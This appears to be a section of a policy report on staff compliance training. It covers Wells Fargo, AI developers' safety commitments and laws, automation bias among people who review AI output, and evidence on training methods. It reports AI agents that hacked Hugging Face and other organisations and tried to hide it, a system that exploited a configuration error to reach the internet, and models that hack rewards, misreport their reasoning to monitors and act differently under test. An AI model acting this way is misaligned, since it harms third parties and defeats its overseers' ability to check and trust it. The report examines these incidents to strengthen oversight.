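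Kimberly Krawiec's argument that compliance programmes may be window dressing fits Wells Fargo well. Its leaders did not want to change a profitable way of selling, and believed they could manage the risk by training staff, catching offenders and punishing them. Training was cheap and did not require changing the sales goals. It also helped the bank blame individuals, because a banker who had taken the course could not claim not to know the rule. On this view, the courses protected the sales goals by making the misconduct look like the fault of a few dishonest employees.

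The argument holds even if everyone involved was sincere. The people who wrote the courses may have wanted to stop the cheating, and the bank's employment lawyers and staff on several task forces recognised the effect of sales pressure. But an executive who can respond to each scandal with a new course may never have to consider a costlier remedy. If so, a course that doesn't change conduct can still do harm by delaying a measure that would work. The false certificates in the US Army add to this worry, because even the Army's evidence that people took the course may be worthless.

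Other controls have weaknesses too, however, and some of these controls depend on training. Fear of punishment can't deter someone who doesn't know an act is forbidden. A new banker whose manager tells him every account comes with a debit card may not realise he needs the customer's consent to issue one. Colleagues won't report a breach they don't recognise, and a police officer has to know about a prisoner's right to a lawyer before he can respect it.

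At Wells Fargo, the people in charge of the controls also misunderstood the problem. Until well into 2015, many of them thought sales misconduct did not harm customers, because they counted only financial losses such as fees. They gave little weight to the misuse of customers' personal information or the opening of accounts without customers' permission. Better training for lawyers, auditors and risk managers might have led them to act sooner, although Tolstedt would still have had the power to resist them.

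Controls also fail when no outsider can observe the act. A bank can search its records for accounts that customers never used, but a patrol in a remote compound may produce no record except its own report. That report may be a cover story, as it was in the Australian killings. Cameras would help, but soldiers can switch them off or leave them behind. Conduct in such places therefore depends heavily on what soldiers are willing to do, and training is one of the few ways to influence that.

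The argument that training is cosmetic is therefore strongest where people know the rule, managers reward them for breaking it and the organisation could check what they do. Wells Fargo met all three conditions, and could have done more to prevent cheating by abolishing its sales goals than by adding another course. It abolished the goals in October 2016, about 14 years after it began training staff not to cheat to meet them.

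## Safety commitments and staff training at AI developers

AI developers have less control than Wells Fargo did over the pressure on their staff, because much of it comes from rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors are racing to build the most capable model. The major developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise to test their models for certain dangers and to add safeguards when a model reaches set thresholds. Staff have to carry out these promises, often shortly before a launch that the company badly wants.

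It is unclear whether any AI developer has measured how training staff in its safety commitments affects their conduct. The evidence in this section comes from the commitments themselves, laws on what AI developers must tell their staff, an experiment with software developers, and incidents and disputes between 2024 and 2026.

### What staff have to do

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. Its list of what a framework must cover translates into these duties for staff:

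- test models for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon
- apply safeguards according to the results
- review the results and the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft and tampering
- manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight
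- identify serious incidents and respond to them

Some of these duties are easy to overlook. A researcher who gives an unreleased model access to the company's network may not see this as a safety decision, because no customer will use the model. Other duties are obvious but expensive to follow, as when a bad test result delays a launch. In the decision model, a checklist could increase the researcher's attention to the rule (a), but it would not reduce the company's gain from launching on time (B).

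Anthropic's and OpenAI's published provisions for staff deal mainly with reporting. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, let staff notify that officer anonymously of possible breaches, and develop internal procedures for safety incidents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework let any employee report a suspected violation under the company's policy on raising concerns.

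Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy through an outside service, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. People at partner research organisations can apparently use the service too. The reporting policy does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic left to policies it had not published at the time of AIWI's analysis.

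In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help people who are unsure whether a rule applies and don't want to accuse a colleague. Asking may also teach them more than a general course would, because the answer concerns a problem they have. Still, employees have to suspect a breach before they can ask about it, so a reporting channel can't replace training.

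### When the commitment changes

Anthropic's staff could rely on the company's best-known promise for less than three years, whereas soldiers can learn the ban on killing prisoners once and rely on it for a whole career. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment, made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, rebuilt the policy around a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and Risk Reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

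In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic stated more clearly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. That is much weaker than a promise to pause, because an employee can't report the company for not doing something optional.

The change also has legal consequences for staff. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who learned the 2025 pledge might therefore report a breach of a rule that no longer exists. SB 53 would still protect a report of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but the employee would need reasonable cause to believe the danger existed, which is harder to establish than a broken pledge.

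Safety policies can change too often for an annual course to keep up with their details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A company could send staff a short notice of each change and keep its longer training for duties that rarely change, such as protecting model weights and reporting bad test results honestly.

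A harder problem is that if a company gives up its most demanding promise when keeping it becomes expensive, employees may conclude that its other promises are negotiable too. But it would be worse to leave a promise on paper that nobody intended to keep, and Anthropic at least changed its policy in public. A company can also argue that if it stops while its rivals continue, less careful developers will have the most advanced models. But every company in a race can make this argument, and if they all do, none will stop.

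### What developers must tell their staff

SB 53 requires developers to give some employees a clear notice of their rights and responsibilities as whistleblowers, but not to train them. The requirement covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whom the law calls "covered employees". The company can either display the notice permanently in the workplace and give an equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

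Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously. They must send the employee monthly updates and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Regular updates make it harder for executives to neglect complaints, as executives at Wells Fargo did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives staff less than SB 53 does. Like SB 53, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that implement their framework. It does not require them to notify staff of their rights, provide an internal reporting channel or train anyone. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

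Earlier versions of the New York law would have required more of developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original act required developers to designate senior compliance staff. A law firm's article in the National Law Review describes an earlier text that also banned retaliation against employees who disclosed serious risks.

In the European Union, developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Measure 8.3, they promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for managing the most serious risks take a reasoned and balanced approach. The measure gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

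- leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk
- people who assess risks have suitable incentives and enough independence to do so without bias
- anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports
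- the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true

None of the seven is staff training. A company could explain its framework in a class, but an email from the chief executive might do as well. The rules on staff therefore compare as follows:

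| | Informing staff | Reporting channel | Internal governance | Duty to train staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Notice of whistleblower rights to covered employees | Anonymous channel at large developers | Described in the framework | None |
| Amended RAISE Act | None | None for staff | Described in the framework | None |
| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Explaining the framework and an annual notice, as examples | Active use, as an example | Promotion of a healthy risk culture | None |

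The anonymous survey is the most useful of the EU's examples for evaluating training, because it would at least measure whether staff understand the framework, though not how they behave. A high number of reports through a reporting channel is as ambiguous as any other count of reported breaches.

Other parts of the Code might do more to protect staff from pressure. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 includes assigning risk monitoring to at least one executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. That executive has less to gain from an early launch than the head of product does. Developers must also assess at least once a year how well they have kept to their framework, including any breaches and the reasons for them. These assessments would be far better evidence of conduct than a survey, if companies wrote them honestly.

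A notice can be enough for an employee who already wants to report a danger and only needs to know where to do so. It seems less likely to change anyone's behaviour, since the bribery policies that Köbis and colleagues tested did not.

### Recognising an incident in time

A developer can't report an incident until someone there notices it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The RAISE Act gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Under the EU Code, companies have five days after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. If an engineer dismisses strange activity in a log as a software fault, the developer may therefore report it weeks late without missing a deadline.

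The rules also define incidents differently. Suppose a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, injures nobody and causes damage far below $1 billion. In California and New York, this would be a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would still not count if the test was designed to bring out that deception. Under the EU Code, the same break-in could be a serious cybersecurity breach even if the model had deceived no one.

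Few engineers would work this out correctly during a busy week. Practice with realistic cases might help, but a company could also have them report anything odd to a specialist, who would classify it. Staff would then only need to learn to make these reports, without having to learn three legal definitions.

### Showing engineers a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested directly whether a written code changes how engineers make decisions. The researchers gave 11 short stories about ethical problems to 105 professional software developers and 63 students, and told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The code had no observed effect on their decisions.

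The participants had no deadline or impatient manager, so the experiment can't show what they would do under pressure. But pressure would probably not make the code more effective. With 168 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement. It also tested only a brief reading, not a course with discussion and practice.

The type of code may matter more. The ACM code sets out general principles, such as avoiding harm, that most people already know. A safety framework can name a particular test and the result that should delay a release, which engineers would not know without being told. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to rely on statements of values, but a weaker reason to doubt that teaching specific duties works. It is unclear whether anyone has since run a similar trial of responsible-AI training with employees at work.

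### Rushed tests in 2024

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an early example of a deadline putting pressure on safety tests. Ayag, writing for the news site Rappler, summarises a Washington Post report in which three anonymous employees said OpenAI had rushed the tests to meet its launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that employees might have found the process stressful. The company had human evaluators ready in different cities to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

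Both accounts could be true. The team may have run every test on its list and still had too little time to repeat a test or investigate a strange result. A record that the tests took place would then prove little more than the US Army's training certificates did.

The employees seem to have known what the process required, since they complained that the company had failed at it. Another training course would not have given them more time, but they might have had it if the company had set a minimum testing period or let the head of testing postpone the launch.

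### Misconfigured tests and late notice in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for a long time, broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the agents also hacked other companies and tried to cover their tracks. In October, OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done in recent months and notifying the organisations affected.

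On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, one of OpenAI's internal systems exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

Nobody gains by misconfiguring a test, so these errors are more like clicking on a simulated phishing email than creating a fake bank account. Training could plausibly help engineers check that a test is cut off from the outside world and notice when a model has escaped. But an automatic check before every test might catch a misconfigured test more reliably, because it would not depend on a tired engineer remembering the training.

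The late notices are harder to explain. A company may not have discovered the attack yet, or it may have suspected one and waited because disclosure is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. The published dates don't show when an employee first became suspicious, so it is unclear whether staff failed to recognise the problem, kept quiet about it or reported it to managers who delayed.

The companies' response is some evidence that safety commitments can hold under commercial pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, though both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. According to Infobae, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has mentioned delaying the early training of a recent model to strengthen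 safety, and PBS quotes its promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But executives made these decisions after serious, publicly known incidents, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether an ordinary employee could stop a project before anything had gone wrong.

### David Robinson on safety culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so probably few people knew the company's written commitments better. He explained his decision in an essay, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Robinson argues that the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than particular rules or laws.

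Robinson thinks that leading AI developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He says that AI companies urgently need to make more use of safety expertise from other fields, and that scientists urgently need to find out how to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

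Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". His agreement makes the criticism more credible, because someone who resigns in protest may remember a company at its worst. Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson about the culture but thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for much more capable systems.

Airlines and nuclear plants train their staff intensively, so Robinson's comparison with them gives some support to training. But he emphasises hiring people who already have the expertise and organising work so that it can tolerate mistakes. His call for new science also points to a limit that armies and banks do not face when they teach their rules. An AI developer can't teach its staff a method of making models safe that nobody has discovered, whereas an army already knows how to hand over a prisoner and can teach its soldiers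 to do it.

### Three dismissed researchers

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers from its safety teams. Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack.

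KJZZ reports that Balesni, Korbak and Wang called OpenAI's official reasons for dismissing them a pretext and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

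OpenAI denies this. It said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with their safety recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports the company's view that the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

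An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. It would help to know how OpenAI treats employees who mishandle information but have not criticised the company. A court could examine this under SB 53. If a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. However, SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

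The dispute also shows that safety staff's duty to protect sensitive information conflicts with their duty to help outside evaluators understand what went wrong. Joyce found a similar conflict in American courses for foreign officers. A course at an AI developer would need to specify what evaluators may see and who can approve an exception, because telling staff to be both careful and open would not resolve the conflict.

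Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may lead remaining employees who believe the company's account to handle documents more carefully, and those who believe Wang's to avoid outside evaluators. A course on speaking up is unlikely to change the second group's minds.

### The concerns Axios reported in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. According to Infobae, the sources described models that learn to cheat during training to earn rewards, and sometimes give false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) adds that models can recognise a test and behave differently in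 it, so a system may appear safer than it is.

The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some proposed keeping the most advanced models for internal use. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold a model back even if that hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had said in a statement on 18 November that it now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

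The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of staff agree with them. But they are not the only ones concerned. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

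In the published accounts of these cases, employees and companies blame deadlines, competition, configuration errors, executives' priorities and gaps in scientific knowledge. The remedies they propose include outside evaluators, stronger evidence of safety, experts from other industries and a slower pace. No one in these accounts blames poor staff training or proposes better training. This is only weak evidence that training doesn't matter, because a reporter covering a hacking incident has little reason to ask how new employees are trained. The accounts also contain no outcome data, such as a comparison of breaches by trained and untrained staff.

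### Where the comparison with soldiers and bankers fails

Deadlines and the fear of speaking up affect AI staff much as they affect soldiers and bankers, but some AI researchers have far more power over their employers. Curi reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that many of them criticise company strategy in public. Employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI's president also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

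A junior trooper in the Australian special forces had nothing like this influence over his patrol commander. Most employees at AI developers probably don't have it either, because it comes from being very hard to replace. A newly hired tester who finds a problem the day before a launch may be in much the same position as the trooper, though with less to fear.

AI developers may also differ from other organisations in who needs persuading. An army or a bank usually trains its staff to keep a rule that its leaders have approved and that staff may be tempted to break. At AI developers, many employees want stricter limits than their leaders have adopted, and the leaders decide when to launch. Raising these employees' reluctance to break a commitment (M) would achieve little, because they are already reluctant. They might gain more from practising how to present a bad test result to an executive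 who wants to launch, especially if the executive had to take part.

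## Training the people who deploy and supervise AI systems

Hospitals, banks and public offices that use AI often promise that a person will check its output. An employee then has to read each recommendation, override it if it is wrong and stop the system if it malfunctions. But the organisation usually bought the system to save time. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation, instead of accepting it and moving on to the next case, may have to explain why, redo the work and miss the day's target.

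Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms that researchers have found in aviation and monitoring work: omission errors, in which people overlook problems that the automated system fails to flag, and commission errors, in which they act on its wrong advice.

### Not noticing that the duty applies

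A reviewer who approves a wrong AI recommendation usually believes it is right, so she does not realise that her duty to override it applies. Wells Fargo bankers who opened accounts without customers' permission, by contrast, usually knew they were breaking a rule. The reviewer is more like the hurried students in Darley and Batson's study who did not see that the man in the doorway might need help. Strengthening her commitment to the rule would achieve little, because she already thinks she is following it.

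Penalties could still help if they made her check more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, task and screen design.

A reviewer can also break the duty knowingly. If she approves a batch of cases without reading them, she knows she hasn't checked them, even though she doesn't know which ones are wrong. She needs enough time to read the cases more than she needs training in spotting errors.

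*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that research on how time pressure affects automation bias conflicts, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. Doing other work at the same time may matter more. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention.

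### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them at work. Article 4 covers staff who work with any AI system. It originally required both groups to ensure that these staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way.

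The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The law specifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The EU's stated reason was that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and added to the burden on small companies in particular. But the weaker duty also applies to large organisations such as hospitals, and it does not require any organisation to show that its staff learned anything.

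The other two provisions cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
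- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

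The duties apply from these dates:

| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for products listed in Annex I, such as some medical devices |
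| Article 26, assigning overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

The later duties will not apply to many systems already in use. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private company could therefore buy recruitment software in 2027 and use it for years without having to assign it a trained overseer under Article 26.

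Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act mentions how much time a reviewer needs. A court might treat time as part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, since other support would be of little use to a reviewer with no time to check. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a company could argue that it may decide caseloads itself.

### Practising with a system that fails

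Article 14 assumes that awareness of automation bias is useful, but people may need to experience a system's failures as well as hear about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. They did several tasks at once, with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

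Those who had experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did and made just as many commission errors. Training with failures helped against the kind of failure participants had experienced. A deployer would probably need to include both missed warnings and wrong recommendations in the exercises, although this experiment did not test that combination. With so few participants, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect on commission errors.

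Parasuraman and Manzey's review is more pessimistic. They conclude that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is consistent with the experiment, which Manzey also worked on, because training can reduce errors without eliminating them. If a course cut a hospital's omission errors by a third, the hospital would have good reason to keep it but would still need other safeguards.

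The finding on teams is also relevant to another of the Act's safeguards, the Article 14 rule that two people must normally verify an identification by certain biometric systems separately before anyone acts on it. The second check is less useful if both people start from the same suggestion on the screen, because they may make the same mistake.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow its mistakes. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.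 Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm that wrong advice did, because half the cases in the second group contained no error. If performance differed only in the flawed cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. Assuming the advice affected only doctors who read it, dividing the 28 points by that share gives a fall of roughly 40 points among those who looked at a flawed recommendation. This rough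 estimate suggests that many of them followed the errors.

The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. They also knew from their training that such systems make mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence that a substantial course on AI does not fully protect people, even when they are not rushed.

The first trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have scored far lower. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to test a behavioural nudge, so it can measure what the nudge adds to training but not what the training achieves. A deployer deciding whether to pay for a 20-hour course needs a trial in which some doctors do not take one.

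Skill in the underlying job seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists were given suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

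*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* likewise found, in a simulation using text-based breast-imaging cases and a language model's risk estimates, that doctors at the higher of two levels of radiology training were much less susceptible. Their odds were about a tenth of those of the other doctors, though only 20 doctors took part. These results may reflect confidence as well as skill, since *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier research in which people followed automation more readily when they trusted it more than their own judgement. If so, teaching reviewers to do the task without the system might protect them better than teaching them about AI, but it would take much longer.

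If a supplier's training course shows only successful examples, deployers risk having staff start work with the same trust in the system that the ten correct suggestions built in Dratsch's study.

The Pakistani trial and the mammogram figures measure how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice. Neither includes doctors working without advice, so they do not show that using AI harms patients overall. The advice was also wrong much more often than a hospital would accept from a real product. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but reviewers might be less alert to each one.

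### Two hundred cases in four hours

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 200 recommendations in a four-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she has time to check only 80. She must leave the other 120 unfinished, approve them unchecked, or give every case less attention than it needs.

The next figures are also invented. Suppose the system is wrong in ten of the 200 cases, the reviewer chooses which cases to check at random, and training raises the share of errors she spots in a proper check from 50 to 90 per cent. On average, she would catch:

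| | Time to check 80 cases | Time to check all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 2 of 10 errors | 5 of 10 errors |
| With training | 3.6 of 10 errors | 9 of 10 errors |

Even a very well-trained reviewer who is short of time catches fewer errors than an untrained reviewer who has enough. Checking all 200 cases would take ten hours, or two and a half shifts, so the deployer would have to hire more reviewers or send fewer cases through the system.

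The deployer could also choose the 80 cases more carefully. If they contained eight of the ten errors, a trained reviewer would catch about seven. But the deployer could then no longer claim that a person checks every decision. It would also need a good way of choosing, because reviewing only the cases in which the system was least confident would miss its confident errors.

Training can't give the reviewer authority either. If her manager judges her by the number of cases she closes, checking carefully will make her look less productive than a colleague who approves everything. She may then start to approve cases unread and record them as checked, as American officers certified training that their soldiers had not done. The deployer would have records of 200 human reviews and could not tell from them that 120 had not happened. To prevent this, the deployer has to let reviewers leave cases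 unapproved without being penalized.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent's supervisor may have to approve some steps of a task, such as changing software or sending messages, while the agent continues with others. This means she can't simply compare one finished recommendation with the evidence. By the time she notices a mistake, the agent may have deleted a file or emailed a customer.

Suppose a supervisor oversees ten agents, each of which asks for approval every five minutes. She receives 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can handle 30 requests an hour, enough to supervise two agents with a little time to spare. A company that gives her ten has in effect decided that she will approve most requests without a proper check.

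Reviewing requests also protects against commission errors only. An agent may do something harmful without asking, and the supervisor makes an omission error if she fails to notice. OpenAI, for example, did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. If Bahner and colleagues' result carries over to agents, a supervisor who has practised only on approval requests may be no better at noticing actions that the agent never mentioned. She would also need to practise on activity logs that contain such actions.

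A supervisor with little time will be tempted to read only the agent's summary of its work, but that summary is also automated output and may leave out the mistake she is looking for. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could make people trust generative AI more than they should, though the studies it identified had not tested this directly. Training could teach supervisors to compare the summary with the files the agent changed, but they would need time to open those files.

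The EU's rules cover some of these supervisors better than others. Article 4 applies whatever the agent does, while Articles 14 and 26 apply only if the agent is a high-risk system. Some agents may qualify, since the 2026 amendments list "Agentic AI" among the technologies that bodies certifying high-risk systems may have to assess. An agent that writes ordinary business software probably doesn't, so its deployer would have to support the supervisor's AI literacy but have no duty under Article 26 to give that person the authority to stop the agent.

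It is unclear whether anyone has run a randomised trial of training for people who supervise agents. Without evidence from such a trial, deployers have more reason to rely on measures that reduce what supervisors have to catch. They can deny agents access to systems they don't need, limit the number of agents per supervisor, and require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, which would leave more time for each request. Supervisors would still need training to recognise dangerous requests, and permission to stop an agent without first asking the manager whose deadline depends on it.

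## Designing and testing a training programme

Anyone who may have to stop an AI agent or delay a launch needs practice in recognising when to do so, and permission to act. The training's designers must therefore decide which situations staff rehearse, who teaches them, how often they practise and what they may do without asking first. Most of the useful evidence comes from factories, farms, hospitals and business schools, where researchers have compared ways of teaching people to work safely or ethically.

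### Practice or a lecture

Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, combined 95 studies covering 20,991 people. They ranked courses by how actively trainees took part. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least active, feedback and programmed instruction were in the middle, and hands-on practice was the most active. Trainees learned more from the more active courses, and accidents, illnesses and injuries fell further. All three kinds of course improved how people worked. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, Burke and colleagues argued that the most active methods were about three times as effective as the least active, but the Burke team's results on safe working were mixed.

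These studies were not randomised. They compared courses in different workplaces, and a company that pays for hands-on practice may also maintain its machines better. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by accepting only randomised trials, and found 22 published between 1996 and 2007.

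In the better trials, training improved safe behaviour by a median of 1.09 standard deviations compared with no training. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average trained worker did better than about 86 per cent of untrained workers. But six of the 13 estimates behind that median came from one Swedish study of office staff, who reported their own behaviour. The typical effect ranged from about 0.3 to 1.5 standard deviations across the five studies, so training probably helps, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

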